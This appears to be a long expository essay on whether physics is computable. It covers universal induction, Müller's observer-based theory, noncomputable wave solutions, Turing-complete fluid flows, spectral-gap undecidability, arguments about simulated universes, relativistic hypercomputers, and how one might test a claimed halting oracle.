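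There is little direct evidence that the universe is a computation. According to *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012), the currently understood laws of physics do not appear to describe a discrete, deterministic and computable universe, although someone might reformulate them so that they do. The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that the universe may be noncomputable, but efforts to find experimental evidence for this have not succeeded either.

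Schmidhuber responds that physicists have only ever manipulated finite strings of symbols, and that any theory of the real numbers in first-order logic also has a countable model. Hutter similarly points out that one could describe a continuous world by recording whether there is a particle at each point with rational coordinates. These replies show that a countable list of bits may be enough to describe the world, but not that a program can produce the list. For example, the sequence h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on is countable, but no program can produce it.

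Schmidhuber's other defence is that computable theories are the simplest ones compatible with what we know. This is circular if the aim is to justify a preference for simplicity, because it uses that preference to support premise 1. Hutter considers assuming that the world has some computable structure no riskier than assuming that classical logic is useful for reasoning about it. That may be a good reason to adopt the assumption, but it does not independently support M.

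### Müller's reversal

The physicist Markus Müller (2019) reverses the argument in *Law without law*. He postulates that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next, then derives the appearance of a world from this, without assuming that there is one.

In the simplest version, a finite string of bits, x, describes everything about an observer's present state, including unconscious memories. The next state adds one bit to x, and the probability of each possible bit is M's prediction, rescaled so that the two probabilities add to 1. These probabilities are supposed to be objective chances, not the observer's beliefs, and to apply even to an insect that cannot form beliefs.

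A computable world and a computable rule that picks out an observer's growing record within it together determine a measure μ for the record. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's chances converge on those given by μ. This is roughly because the mixture M gives μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), and the convergence theorem covers records sampled from μ. The observer will then seem to live in the world that corresponds to μ. Simpler worlds have higher guaranteed probabilities, but the information needed to locate the observer still lowers them, because K(μ) includes the rule that picks out the record.

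The theory uses Turing machines only to define the probabilities. It does not imply that the universe is a computation, so it avoids the objections about grids and clocks, but it assumes the connection between M and observation that Hutter tried to derive. Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, motivates the postulate by noting that if the laws of physics are computable, M's predictions eventually agree with those of known physics. For the same reason, ordinary experiments cannot readily distinguish his theory from the view that there is a computable external world.

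In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen challenges the theory and Müller defends it. McQueen asks what the probabilities are about. If they concern a self that moves from one state to another, surgery that turned one person into two would leave one of the resulting people without a self. If selves are just series of connected states, something has to connect those states. Physical continuity cannot connect them in a theory without a fundamental world, and psychological continuity is not enough, since every possible continuation of a state exists. Müller replies that the theory treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question and does not need a concept of the self. He compares this to quantum theory, which physicists use to make successful predictions although they disagree about what its probabilities mean.

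McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Some cosmological models imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains. Müller claims that an observer should nevertheless expect ordinary experiences to continue, because M assigns higher probability to regular continuations. McQueen responds that a Boltzmann brain's state might contain unconscious information about its chaotic surroundings, in which case M would predict its disintegration. Müller answers that the vast majority of such brains would have almost no correlation with their surroundings, so their states would not contain this information.

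Müller concedes that the meaning of the probabilities needs further work, and that existing publications contain too little about how observers should make predictions when they know only part of their own state. Both authors also acknowledge that the comparison with quantum theory is limited. Physicists can test quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment many times and comparing results, but Müller's private chances cannot, in general, be tested publicly in this way.

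## Continuous equations whose solutions cannot be computed

Gandy's theorem and the cellular automata of digital physics describe worlds made of discrete parts, but most established physics uses differential equations, which relate continuously varying quantities, such as pressure or voltage, to their rates of change. For many computable equations, a computable initial state leads only to computable later states, but the equation for ordinary waves is an exception.

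### Computable functions of real numbers

A function F of a real number is computable if a program can approximate F(x) to any requested accuracy, given approximations to x as close as it needs. The number x need not be computable. Myrvold notes in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* that the approximations could just as well come from a "magic box".

The program has to produce its answer after reading only finitely many digits of x, so the answer must also be right for every other number that begins with those digits. A computable function is therefore continuous, so even the step function H(x), which is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, is not computable. To prove this, Myrvold defines a number xₙ for each program n. If program n never stops, xₙ is 0, and if it stops after w steps, xₙ is −2^(−w). Running program n for k steps gives xₙ to within 2^(−k), so a single program can compute all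 these numbers. But H(xₙ) is 0 if program n stops and 1 if it runs forever, so a program for H would solve the halting problem.

*Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* calls the exclusion of step functions counterintuitive. It points out that a step function with a computable jump becomes computable if one judges an approximation by its average error instead of its largest error. The choice of error measure also matters for waves.

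### A computable function with a noncomputable slope

The logician John Myhill showed in 1971 that a computable function can have a continuous derivative that is not computable. A simple construction of this kind starts with a smooth function b(x) that has a dip followed by a hump. It is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1, stays between heights −1 and 1, and passes through zero at x = 0 with a slope of 1. Shrinking both its height and width by a factor of 2^w gives 2^(−w) b(2^w x), which still has a slope of 1 at x = 0.

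Now add up one bump for each program that stops:

f(x) = Σ 2^(−n) · 2^(−w) b(2^w x),

where the sum runs over the programs n that stop, and w is the number of steps that program n takes.

This function is computable. Programs that take more than k steps contribute bumps lower than 2^(−k), and programs numbered above k have weights totaling at most 2^(−k). Running the first k programs for k steps each therefore gives f(x) with an error below 2 · 2^(−k).

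Every bump has a slope of 1 at x = 0, however small the bump is, so the slope of f there is the sum of 2^(−n) over every n for which program n stops. If program 1 stops after a million steps, for example, its bump adds one half to the slope of f at 0 but less than 2^(−1,000,000) to the height of f. The slope of f at 0 is the number c whose binary digits after the point are h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on. These digits show which programs stop, so no program can calculate c.

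At every other computable point the slope is computable, because only the bumps wide enough to reach that point contribute. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, describe a function made of sine waves that has the same property. They also show that slopes like c are limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value. The guesses are the average slopes of f over shorter and shorter intervals, but no program can provide a bound on the remaining error.

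### A wave that becomes noncomputable

Richards and Pour-El (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, found a wave in three-dimensional space that is computable at time 0 but not at time 1, although the equation and the initial state allow only one solution. In units where waves travel at speed 1, the equation for the height u of the wave is

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z².

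Boche and Pohl give a short derivation for a wave that is the same in all directions. Applied to the function f above, it goes as follows:

1. At time 0 the wave is at rest, and its height at distance r from a centre is q(r) = f(r − 1). All the bumps therefore lie on a spherical shell of radius 1. The initial wave is computable because f is.
2. According to the solution formula, the height at the centre at time t is the derivative, with respect to t, of t times the average initial height at distance t.
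3. That average is q(t), so the height at the centre is q(t) + t·q′(t).
4. At time 1 this equals f(0) + f′(0). Since f(0) is zero, the height is c.

A program that computed the wave at time 1 would therefore compute c, which is impossible. The physical mechanism is focusing, in which ripples from all parts of the shell reach the centre at the same moment. A bump shrunk to a trillionth of its height and width still raises the centre as much as the original would.

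The example relies on three dimensions. In one dimension, a wave that starts at rest splits into two halves that move apart, so its height at x is ½[f(x + t) + f(x − t)]. This formula contains no derivative, and the wave stays computable. The example also uses an initial wave whose slope is continuous but lacks a derivative at some points, so the solution satisfies the wave equation only in a generalized sense.

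No program can reliably recognize such cases in advance. Boche and Pohl consider a wave whose height at some later point is noncomputable, and multiply the initial wave by a computable number λ that is zero or positive. The later height is then computable only if λ is zero. No program can decide this for every computable λ, because a nonzero digit may follow any number of initial zeros.

### Which equations preserve computability

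Pour-El and Richards (2017), in *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications*, explain such examples with a general theorem from 1983. It concerns linear operators, which turn one function into another so that adding or scaling the inputs adds or scales the outputs. Differentiation is a linear operator, and so is the rule that takes a wave at time 0 to the same wave at time 1. To apply the theorem, one first chooses a norm, a measure of a function's size, such as its greatest height. An operator is bounded if its output is never larger than some fixed multiple of its input.

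The theorem requires the operator to be closed, meaning that if a sequence of inputs and the corresponding outputs both converge, the operator takes the limit of the inputs to the limit of the outputs. It also requires a computable list of simple functions, such as polynomials, whose combinations can approximate every function in the space, and a program that can calculate the operator's output for each function on the list. Under these conditions, the operator turns every computable function in its domain into a computable function if and only if it is bounded.

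Boundedness is enough because it limits the error. A program can approximate the input by a combination of the simple functions and apply the operator to that combination. If the error in the input is at most ε and the operator multiplies sizes by at most B, the error in the output is at most Bε. If the operator is unbounded, arbitrarily small inputs can have outputs of size 1. Adding up one such input for each program that stops, and making it smaller the longer the program runs, gives a computable input with an uncomputable output, by the same method as for f.

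If a function's size is its greatest height, differentiation is unbounded, since sin(nx)/n is only 1/n high but has a slope of 1 at x = 0. The wave operator is also unbounded, because waves can focus. The heat operator is bounded, because the highest temperature in an isolated body never rises. *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory* contrasts waves with heat, whose later temperatures are always computable if the starting temperatures are.

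The theorem does not cover nonlinear equations, such as those for planets attracting one another. The planetary equations are ordinary differential equations, which describe how a finite list of numbers changes over time, and *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* gives a separate argument for equations of this type. If the rates of change are computable and vary at most in proportion to changes in the state, a standard method of successive approximations computes the unique solution, at least for a limited time. Without this condition, the solution may not be unique, and some computable equations of this type have no computable solution.

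### Changing the norm

An operator can be unbounded under one norm and bounded under another. *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 2002) uses this fact to challenge the idea that real waves might be noncomputable. It proves that, in two settings, a program can compute the wave at a later time.

In one setting, the program receives approximations to the initial slopes as well as the initial heights. By this standard, the initial wave in the example above is already noncomputable, because one of its slopes is the noncomputable number c.

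The other setting uses Sobolev norms, which typically measure a wave by the average squares of its heights and slopes. These norms are closely related to the wave's energy, and Pour-El and Richards had already shown in 1983 that waves preserve computability when energy defines the norm. Under Sobolev norms, the initial wave in the example still counts as computable. A bump that is 2^w times narrower is just as steep, but over a shell 2^w times thinner, so it has roughly 2^w times less energy. The later wave is also computable, because the spike that a bump produces at the centre is only about as wide as the bump, and these norms do not determine the height at a single point.

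There is a good physical reason to prefer such a norm, which is that no detector measures the height at a single point. Suppose a detector averages the wave over a ball of radius R around the centre, where R is less than 1. From the solution formula, its reading at time 1 is

(3/2R³) ∫ r(r − 1) q(r) dr,

with the integral running from 1 − R to 1 + R. The formula contains an integral of the initial heights and no derivative, so the reading is computable for any computable R, however small.

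In a post to a mailing list, Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considered whether someone could still use the 1981 wave to build a machine that calculates what no Turing machine can. He discussed three attempts:

- The experimenter prepares the initial wave exactly. This would require getting infinitely many details right, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many.
- The experimenter prepares a series of waves whose heights come closer and closer to the right ones. The results at time 1 need not converge, because tiny errors in height can have large effects.
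- The experimenter matches the slopes too. The results then converge on the noncomputable wave, but no program can tell the experimenter which slopes to prepare.

Weihrauch concluded that such a machine was very unlikely, though he admitted that it is unclear how to show satisfactorily that an experiment is impossible. His arguments limit what an experimenter can do, but they don't rule out a natural wave that starts with noncomputable slopes, since a wave can have a slope without anything calculating it. The noncomputability would then come from the initial state, not from the wave equation.

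### Noncomputability that survives small disturbances

Real systems are never perfectly isolated, so a property that disappears under the slightest disturbance may have little physical meaning. Graça and Zhong (2021), in *Robustness of non-computability*, call noncomputability robust if it also holds for every input close enough to the original one. They found that whether noncomputability is robust depends on the quantity being computed.

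The derivative of a function on a finite interval is never robustly noncomputable, because polynomials with rational coefficients, whose derivatives are computable, come arbitrarily close to any such function in both height and slope. Graça and Zhong give a robust example on the infinite line, a function with a bump near each whole number n for which program n stops. Any nearby function must match its slopes to within the same fixed tolerance at every whole number, so one can still tell from the nearby function's slopes which programs stop. Graça and Zhong prove no such result for waves, and agree that noncomputability disappears for waves under an appropriate norm.

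Graça and Zhong's main positive result is that a computable system can have a basin of attraction that no program can compute. A sink is a resting state that attracts all nearby states, and its basin is the set of starting states that eventually approach it. In their system, a point in three-dimensional space jumps to a new position at every step, according to a computable rule. At points with whole-number coordinates, the rule carries out the steps of a universal Turing machine, and the state in which the machine has stopped is a sink. The starting point for a program is therefore in the basin if and only if the program stops, which no program can decide in general.

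This result survives small changes to the rule because the rule corrects errors. If a point is within ¼ of one that represents a state of the machine, the distance between them shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. Changing the rule slightly adds a small error at each step, but the errors do not build up. The changed system still has a sink near the original one, and its basin is still noncomputable. *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (2023) extends the result to a system that moves continuously in seven dimensions.

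A smooth flow that points inwards at the edge of a flat disk can have a noncomputable basin, but this is not robust, because an arbitrarily small change to the flow is enough to make its basin computable. The three-dimensional system also needs unlimited space, since its coordinates encode a tape of unlimited length, and the change to the rule has to stay small throughout that space.

A basin of attraction is defined by a system's behavior in the infinite future. Graça and Zhong regard its noncomputability as a continuous version of the halting problem. It doesn't make a device more powerful than a Turing machine, and the same applies to idealized fluid flows that simulate computers. If the system starts in a computable state and an observer records its successive states, rounded in a computable way, the record is still computable.

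### What an observer's readings reveal

Observers record readings of finite precision, and universal induction requires only that the probabilities of those readings be computable. Pérez Castillo points out that an experiment's finite reports amount to computing a real quantity only if there is also a rule for choosing settings, such as the number of repetitions, that guarantee any requested accuracy. But he assumes that the reports themselves are computable, so his argument cannot show that finite precision removes noncomputability.

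Rounding can even make a computable sequence noncomputable. Suppose the voltage in experiment n is the number xₙ from Myrvold's proof. The sequence of voltages is computable, but a perfect meter that showed only whether each voltage was negative would solve the halting problem.

Random error in the meter removes this problem. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 volts, the probability of a negative reading changes smoothly with the voltage. Running program n for 25 steps is enough to calculate this probability to within one in a million. If the program has not stopped by then, the voltage is so close to zero that treating it as zero still gives that precision.

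Myrvold finds a similar pattern in quantum mechanics. For a certain computable quantum state and a computable quantity measured on it, the probability of a result strictly between 0 and 1 is noncomputable. But the result can also be exactly 0, and including 0 in the interval makes the probability exactly 1. No real instrument could distinguish 0 from every slightly larger number. Myrvold proves that the probabilities are computable for intervals that have computable endpoints and contain no eigenvalues, which are special values like this 0.

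Myrvold argues that a precise prediction is testable only if small changes in the data do not greatly affect it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard had made a related point about Laplace's equation, which describes steady temperatures among other things. If a solution is zero along a line and its rate of change there never exceeds 0.05, it can still reach values of about 600,000 one unit away. All the examples of noncomputability that Myrvold reviews involve some discontinuity of this sort, and he is tempted to conjecture that this is always so. But he cautions that most of the known results concern linear equations. A nonlinear equation might have solutions that depend continuously on the data but are noncomputable even when the data are computable.

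Neither rounding nor random error helps if the measured quantity is itself noncomputable. Suppose a voltage is exactly the noncomputable number c, and a meter repeatedly shows whether it is above one half. A perfect meter would give the same answer every time, so the record would be computable. The random error that fixed the previous example adds information about c to this record. The probability p of a "yes" rises steadily with the voltage, so anyone who could calculate p could also calculate c, which means p is noncomputable.

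A system can also amplify its own hidden digits, so that coarse readings are enough to recover them. Suppose a pointer starts a fraction c of the way around a dial, and each step doubles that fraction and drops any whole turns. An observer who records only which half of the dial the pointer is in at each step obtains the binary digits of c one after another. The noisy meter is far slower, since each further binary digit takes about four times as many readings as the one before.

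## Undecidable questions in physics and machines that might answer them

Even when a physical system's law and starting state are computable, there can be questions about it that no single program can answer in every case, usually about what the system does over unlimited time or at unlimited size. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. The halting problem is the standard example. The term applies to families because, for any one question, some program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which one.

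Researchers usually prove that a physical question is undecidable by designing a system that carries out the steps of a universal Turing machine, so that answering the question would reveal whether the machine halts.

### A point moving in a square

The physicist Cristopher Moore did this in 1991 with a point that jumps around a square. *Towards a Fluid Computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) describes his encoding. The symbols on the machine's tape from the head rightwards become the digits of the point's vertical coordinate, and those to the left of the head become the digits of its horizontal coordinate. The coordinates are in base 3, with the digit 0 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 2 for the symbol 1. If the tape from the head rightwards reads 1, 0, 1 and then only 0s, the vertical coordinate is 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 20/27. A few digits near the head also record the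 machine's internal state.

Since the digit 1 never occurs, gaps separate the points in the square into blocks, one for each combination of the digits near the head. A step of the machine changes only those digits and then shifts the tape. In the square, this moves each block as a whole, stretching it by a power of 3 in one direction and squeezing it by the same factor in the other. A finite table of block movements therefore specifies the whole law.

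The machine stops if and only if the point eventually enters a block that represents the stopped state, so no program can decide for every starting point whether the point will enter such a block. Prediction over unlimited time fails here even though the starting points are exact fractions, whereas in chaos, long-term prediction fails because small errors in the starting point grow.

The idealization is infinite precision. Changing the nth cell from the head changes a coordinate by 2/3ⁿ. In a square one metre wide, the change for the 21st cell is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom. A universal machine may need any number of cells.

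### Fluids that simulate Turing machines

Moore also asked whether a flowing liquid could compute. Cardona and colleagues showed that it can if the liquid is ideal, meaning incompressible and without viscosity. The Euler equations describe such liquids. A flow is Turing complete, in their sense, if, for some universal machine, every input has a computable starting point and a computable target region such that a particle released at the point reaches the region if and only if the machine stops on that input. The point and the region must be computable because otherwise the choice of region could already encode whether the machine stops.

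One of their flows takes place in a three-dimensional sphere, the surface of a ball in four dimensions. They fill the gaps in Moore's square to get a smooth transformation of a disk, then design a flow that crosses the disk repeatedly. Each time a particle returns to the disk, it arrives where the transformation sends it. A theorem of John Etnyre and Robert Ghrist guarantees that this flow solves the Euler equations for some way of measuring distances in the sphere. The distances are the usual ones outside a ring-shaped region, but inside it they have to fit the flow.

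Cardona and colleagues also construct a flow in ordinary flat space. A plane in the fluid contains parallel strips, one for each input. A streamline runs along each strip, and its position across the strip after k units of length encodes the machine's configuration after k steps. They call this flow non-physical because it has infinite energy. It tolerates disturbances only if they fade quickly with distance, because the target range of positions for a configuration can be arbitrarily narrow. If the tape has ten 1s in a row from the head onwards, the target range takes up less than 10⁻⁹⁷⁰ of the strip's width.

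Real liquids have viscosity, which turns motion into heat, and obey the Navier–Stokes equations. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing Complete Navier-Stokes Steady States via Cosymplectic Geometry*, found steady Turing-complete flows for these equations too. In these flows, the viscous forces cancel everywhere, whatever the viscosity. Such a flow can keep moving at every point only in a space with a suitable overall shape, such as a box whose opposite faces are joined. The construction also requires deforming the distances in that space, generally by a large amount.

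The sphere and the joined box are both compact, which here means finite in size and without an edge. Cardona and colleagues cite a theorem that no Turing-complete system on a compact space can withstand small disturbances. This is consistent with Graça and Zhong's result, since their noncomputable basin of attraction withstands disturbances but needs unlimited space.

Wolpert and Korbel point out another limitation, which is that a particle's path shows at most whether the machine stops with one particular result. Finding out what the result is would require a second system that watched a separate run for every possible result.

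### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, in the limit of infinite size. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can always decide, from the forces between neighbouring particles, whether there is a gap. They designed forces for which the answer depends on whether a given program stops.

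The idealization here is an infinitely large sample. For a finite sample whose particles each have finitely many states, a program can calculate the energies to any accuracy. But results for small samples do not show whether the infinite system has a gap, because the gap may open or close at a size that no program can predict.

Wolpert and Korbel report similar results about whether a quantum system reaches thermal equilibrium and about phase transitions, abrupt changes such as melting. One family of quantum systems has exactly one phase transition, but its location depends on Chaitin's constant, the uncomputable probability that a universal machine stops when coin flips supply its program. Wolpert and Korbel consider it debatable whether such results reveal anything about nature or are artifacts of the mathematics in theories such as quantum mechanics.

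None of these examples is an obstacle to universal induction. As with noncomputable basins of attraction, the undecidable questions are about the whole infinite record. A program can still calculate each entry, such as which block Moore's point is in or the energy of a finite sample, rounded in a computable way.

### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that undecidability makes it impossible for the universe to be a computer simulation. In outline, their argument is:

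1. An algorithmic theory of everything would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules of inference, and it would be able to express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if such a system is consistent, some true statements in its language have no proof.
3. Some of these truths are physical facts, for example about the microscopic states of black holes, so reality contains more than any algorithm can generate.
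4. A simulation is an algorithm, so no simulation could reproduce all of reality.

Faizal and colleagues propose adding to physics a "truth predicate" that certifies truths no algorithm can derive. They believe that something in nature corresponds to it, and cite the undecidability of the spectral gap and of thermal equilibrium as evidence.

Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that running a rule does not require proving theorems about it. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The Game of Life can simulate a universal Turing machine, so no program can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because calculating the next state doesn't require answering that question.

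This reply seems to me decisive.

A complete record of a pattern's first million steps is itself a proof of what the pattern looks like at step 1,000,000. The state of a particular cell at a particular time is therefore always provable, and the unprovable truths about such a world all concern what happens over unlimited time or space. A simulation can produce every cell at every step without settling them. Whether a material has a spectral gap is a question of this kind, because the gap is defined for an infinite material.

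Faizal and colleagues also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, which concerns statements that the Kolmogorov complexity of a particular string exceeds a certain bound. They take it to mean that every statement above a certain complexity is undecidable. The statement that a very complex number equals itself is a counterexample, because it is very complex but has a one-line proof.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, objects that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, because nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity. *Timeless Projection and Counterspace* (2025) accepts that the deepest level of reality is not algorithmic, but argues that a simulation would only have to reproduce what observers can measure. Its account of physics is speculative, but this distinction does not depend on it. *Computation Without a Simulator*, a post on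 the forum LessWrong, argues that we should expect incompleteness in a universe that is itself a computation, and that such a universe needs no outside computer to run it.

The replies do not show that the universe is computable. As Redden notes, a simulation would fail if getting from one physical state to the next required solving an undecidable problem. That would be hypercomputation, and there is no evidence of it.

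### Machines that speed up

In *Hypercomputation*, Ord (2002), like Piccinini, distinguishes what physics allows people to harness from what a Turing machine can simulate. To use physics to solve the halting problem, people would need a way to learn that a program never stops without waiting forever.

An accelerating machine, which the mathematician Hermann Weyl described in 1927, would remove the wait. Its first step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, so infinitely many steps fit into one second. Suppose the machine runs program n and turns on a lamp if the program stops. After one second, the lamp should be on if program n stops and off if it runs forever.

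Such a machine would soon need an enormous amount of energy. Its 200th step would have to take 2^(−200) seconds. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast a system with a given energy can compute, this requires about 2.7 × 10²⁶ joules, or 70% of what the Sun radiates in a second. Each later step would need twice as much as the one before.

Philosophers also dispute whether the idea makes sense. In 1954 James Thomson imagined someone switching a lamp on and off infinitely many times in a fixed period, and argued that it could be neither on nor off at the end. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description covers only the moments before the end, so it doesn't determine whether the lamp is on or off at the end.

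In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Vincent Müller (2011) uses this exchange to pose a dilemma. If an accelerating machine's steps don't determine its state at the end, it has no output. A rule that the display changes only when the machine changes it would fix this, but then some programs lead to a contradiction. For example, a program that showed the digits of π one after another would leave the last digit of π on the display, but π has no last digit.

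The π example shows that no display can change infinitely often and still keep its last value, but the lamp for the halting problem changes at most once, so it does not lead to this contradiction. Vincent Müller looks for a principle that would allow the lamp but forbid the π display, and finds none. For instance, the principle that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes would forbid both, because he regards a lamp that stays off as an effect of all the machine's steps. This last claim is doubtful, since a silent smoke alarm is informative because smoke would have set it off, and its silence does not need a separate cause at every moment.

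### Endless computations in an observer's past

General relativity seems to allow an endless computation on a computer that never speeds up. The time a clock measures between two events depends on its path, so two people who part and meet again may have aged by different amounts. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a clock on one path would measure infinite time, yet that whole path lies in the past of a single event that an observer can reach in a finite time.

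A computer travelling along the endless path can run program n and send a light signal if the program stops. An observer at the event can tell whether the program ever stops by checking whether a signal has arrived.

Borsten and Kim discuss two spacetimes in which an observer can receive all the signals from an endlessly running computer within a finite time. The first is anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a negative cosmological constant, whereas the constant in our universe appears to be positive. The computer keeps accelerating outwards and has infinite time by its own clock, while the observer stays behind. The second is a rotating black hole, which has an inner horizon as well as an outer one. The computer stays outside forever and sends its signals into the hole. An observer who falls in reaches the inner horizon in a finite time, and by then every signal has arrived.

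Both examples are solutions of Einstein's equations, so classical general relativity alone does not rule out a device that solves the halting problem. But these solutions leave out quantum effects.

### Quantum limits on the speed-up

Borsten and Kim define the speed-up α as the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer. In flat space, an observer can gain time only by accelerating, like the travelling twin in the twin paradox, who returns younger than the one who stayed at home. Suppose the observer accelerates at a constant rate a for a time τ, and the computer coasts between the same two events. In units where the speed of light, the reduced Planck constant and Boltzmann's constant are all 1, the speed-up is

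α = sinh(aτ/2) / (aτ/2),

where sinh y = (e^y − e^(−y))/2. The speed-up therefore grows almost exponentially with τ. Forty years of acceleration as strong as Earth's gravity would give the computer about 900 million years.

The limit comes from the Unruh effect, a prediction of quantum field theory that an accelerating observer finds empty space filled with heat radiation at a temperature of a/2π. An observer who can survive temperatures only up to T must keep a below 2πT. The speed-up is then at most sinh(πTτ)/(πTτ), which is never more than e^(πTτ), so

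ln α ≤ πTτ.

This bound is extremely generous. For an observer who survives room temperature for one second, it allows ln α to be about 10¹⁴. Reaching that value would take an acceleration nearly 10²² times Earth's gravity, which would destroy any observer long before the heat did.

A computer with any finite limit on its running time cannot solve the halting problem. If it has a billion years to run, it can identify the programs that stop within a billion years, but the others may stop later. No program can calculate how much time would be enough, because one could then solve the halting problem by waiting that long.

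Borsten and Kim find limits in other settings too:

- In de Sitter space, which expands because of a positive cosmological constant, the speed-up of a uniformly accelerating observer levels off at 2πTL, where L is the radius of the space.
- In a space that closes on itself like a circle, an observer can travel around it and return without accelerating, so there is no Unruh radiation. But the energy of the vacuum in a closed space, known as the Casimir effect, produces a momentum that grows with the observer's speed. The speed-up is at most proportional to the square root of the momentum that the observer can survive.
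- In anti-de Sitter space, the accelerating computer is exposed to radiation at a constant temperature T. It rarely meets a particle with enough energy E to destroy it, but given infinite time it is certain to. It can expect to last for a time of roughly e^(E/T), which is finite, and ln α is at most about 4Eτ.

A rotating black hole is more complicated because black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, so the computer outside would have only a finite time to run. A conserved charge might halt the evaporation, but several conjectures about quantum gravity imply that it cannot. One could instead surround the hole with radiation at the hole's temperature to replace the energy it loses. But the computer would then sit in that radiation, and a sufficiently energetic particle would eventually destroy it.

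The fall can take arbitrarily little time by the observer's own clock, so a single fall can exceed the flat-space bound on the rate of speed-up. The bound holds only as an average over long times, and only if the observer cannot pass through the inner horizon and repeat the process in a new region. To rule this out, Borsten and Kim rely on a principle proposed by physicists Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, which implies that anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up. Black holes with the maximum possible rotation or charge have zero temperature and need not harm the computer, so this principle is the main obstacle for these black holes.

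The bounds are therefore not a general theorem about all spacetimes, and some of them depend on unproven conjectures. Borsten and Kim also assume that the observer and the computer are large physical bodies, which excludes an observer who consists purely of information and could travel as a light signal, for which no time passes. The speed-up for such an observer would be infinite, but this alone would not solve the halting problem. If the signal travels to a distant mirror and back, the computer can run only for the finite time of the round trip.

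An endless computation also needs unlimited memory. A computer with N possible states that has not stopped after N steps must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat itself forever. An ordinary computer can therefore solve the halting problem for any machine of fixed size, given enough time and memory. Since the Bekenstein bound limits the number of states in a region of given size and energy, the computer on the endless path would have to keep growing. Borsten and Kim consider ways around this, such as storing information in a huge number of particle types, and argue that quantum gravity limits these as well.

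### Testing a supposed halting oracle

If someone built a device that seemed to solve the halting problem, it would be hard to confirm that it was a halting oracle. Wolpert and Korbel mention a suggestion that the Church–Turing thesis is better understood as being about whether anyone could ever confirm such an ability than about whether a physical system could have it.

Running a program can never confirm that it runs forever, although a mathematical proof sometimes can. If the testers accept only proofs from a fixed set of true axioms, an ordinary computer could give the right answer in every case they are able to check, and no answer in the rest. It would run each program while searching through all possible proofs from those axioms, and answer as soon as the program stopped or it found a proof that the program never stops.

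A finite set of tests also has a finite list of correct answers, which a fraudulent device could store. It could even store only the number of test programs that stop. If its builder knows that exactly 412 of 1,000 programs stop, the device can run all 1,000 side by side until 412 have stopped, then correctly report that the other 588 never will. Storing the number 412 takes no more than ten bits.

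These imitation methods can be extremely slow, so speed would be evidence in the device's favour. Suppose testers chose thousands of programs after receiving the device, it answered immediately, and it correctly predicted that programs would stop even when they took months to do so. The device would be unlikely to be using stored answers, and would probably have access to far more computation than any known machine.

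However, correct answers would not show that the device had access to anything infinite. A device that ran each program for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and answered "never" if it had not stopped by then, would be right about every program that the testers could run to completion. The testers could show that it was fallible with a program that counts to 10²⁰⁰, which obviously stops, unless the device also searched for proofs and found one that the program stops.

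Stronger support could come from a physical theory. If a well-tested theory of gravity implied that the device received signals from an endless computation, we would have reason to trust even the answers that nobody could check. But the evidence for the theory would also be finitely many measurements of limited precision, and a theory that gave the computer an extremely long but finite time might fit them equally well. Classical general relativity and the quantum effects that Borsten and Kim describe differ in this way. Because the device's checkable answers could be the same under both theories, we would have to choose between them by their other predictions and their simplicity.

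Ordinary calculators raise a milder form of this problem, since testing a finite set of sums can't prove that a calculator would add every pair of numbers correctly. But anyone who doubts a particular sum can work it out on paper. Any fixed method of checking a halting oracle would leave some answers that it could never confirm.

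## Quantum randomness and computable probabilities

Halting oracles are hypothetical, but radioactive decay is observable, and apparently no program could produce its outcomes. In the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance when an atom will decay or which way a photon will go at a half-silvered mirror. An endless sequence of such outcomes is almost certainly noncomputable. A common objection to universal induction concludes from this that the physical world lies outside the class of sources that Solomonoff's predictor, M, can learn.

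### A sequence and its law

The objection fails because the convergence theorem requires only that the probability law behind a sequence be computable, not the sequence itself. The law for fair coin flips is computable, so M's forecasts of the flips converge to one half with probability 1, and no predictor could do better. Markus Müller likewise formulates the physical Church–Turing thesis in terms of probabilities, so that an algorithm can compute the probabilities of any experiment's outcomes from its description, though not the outcomes themselves.

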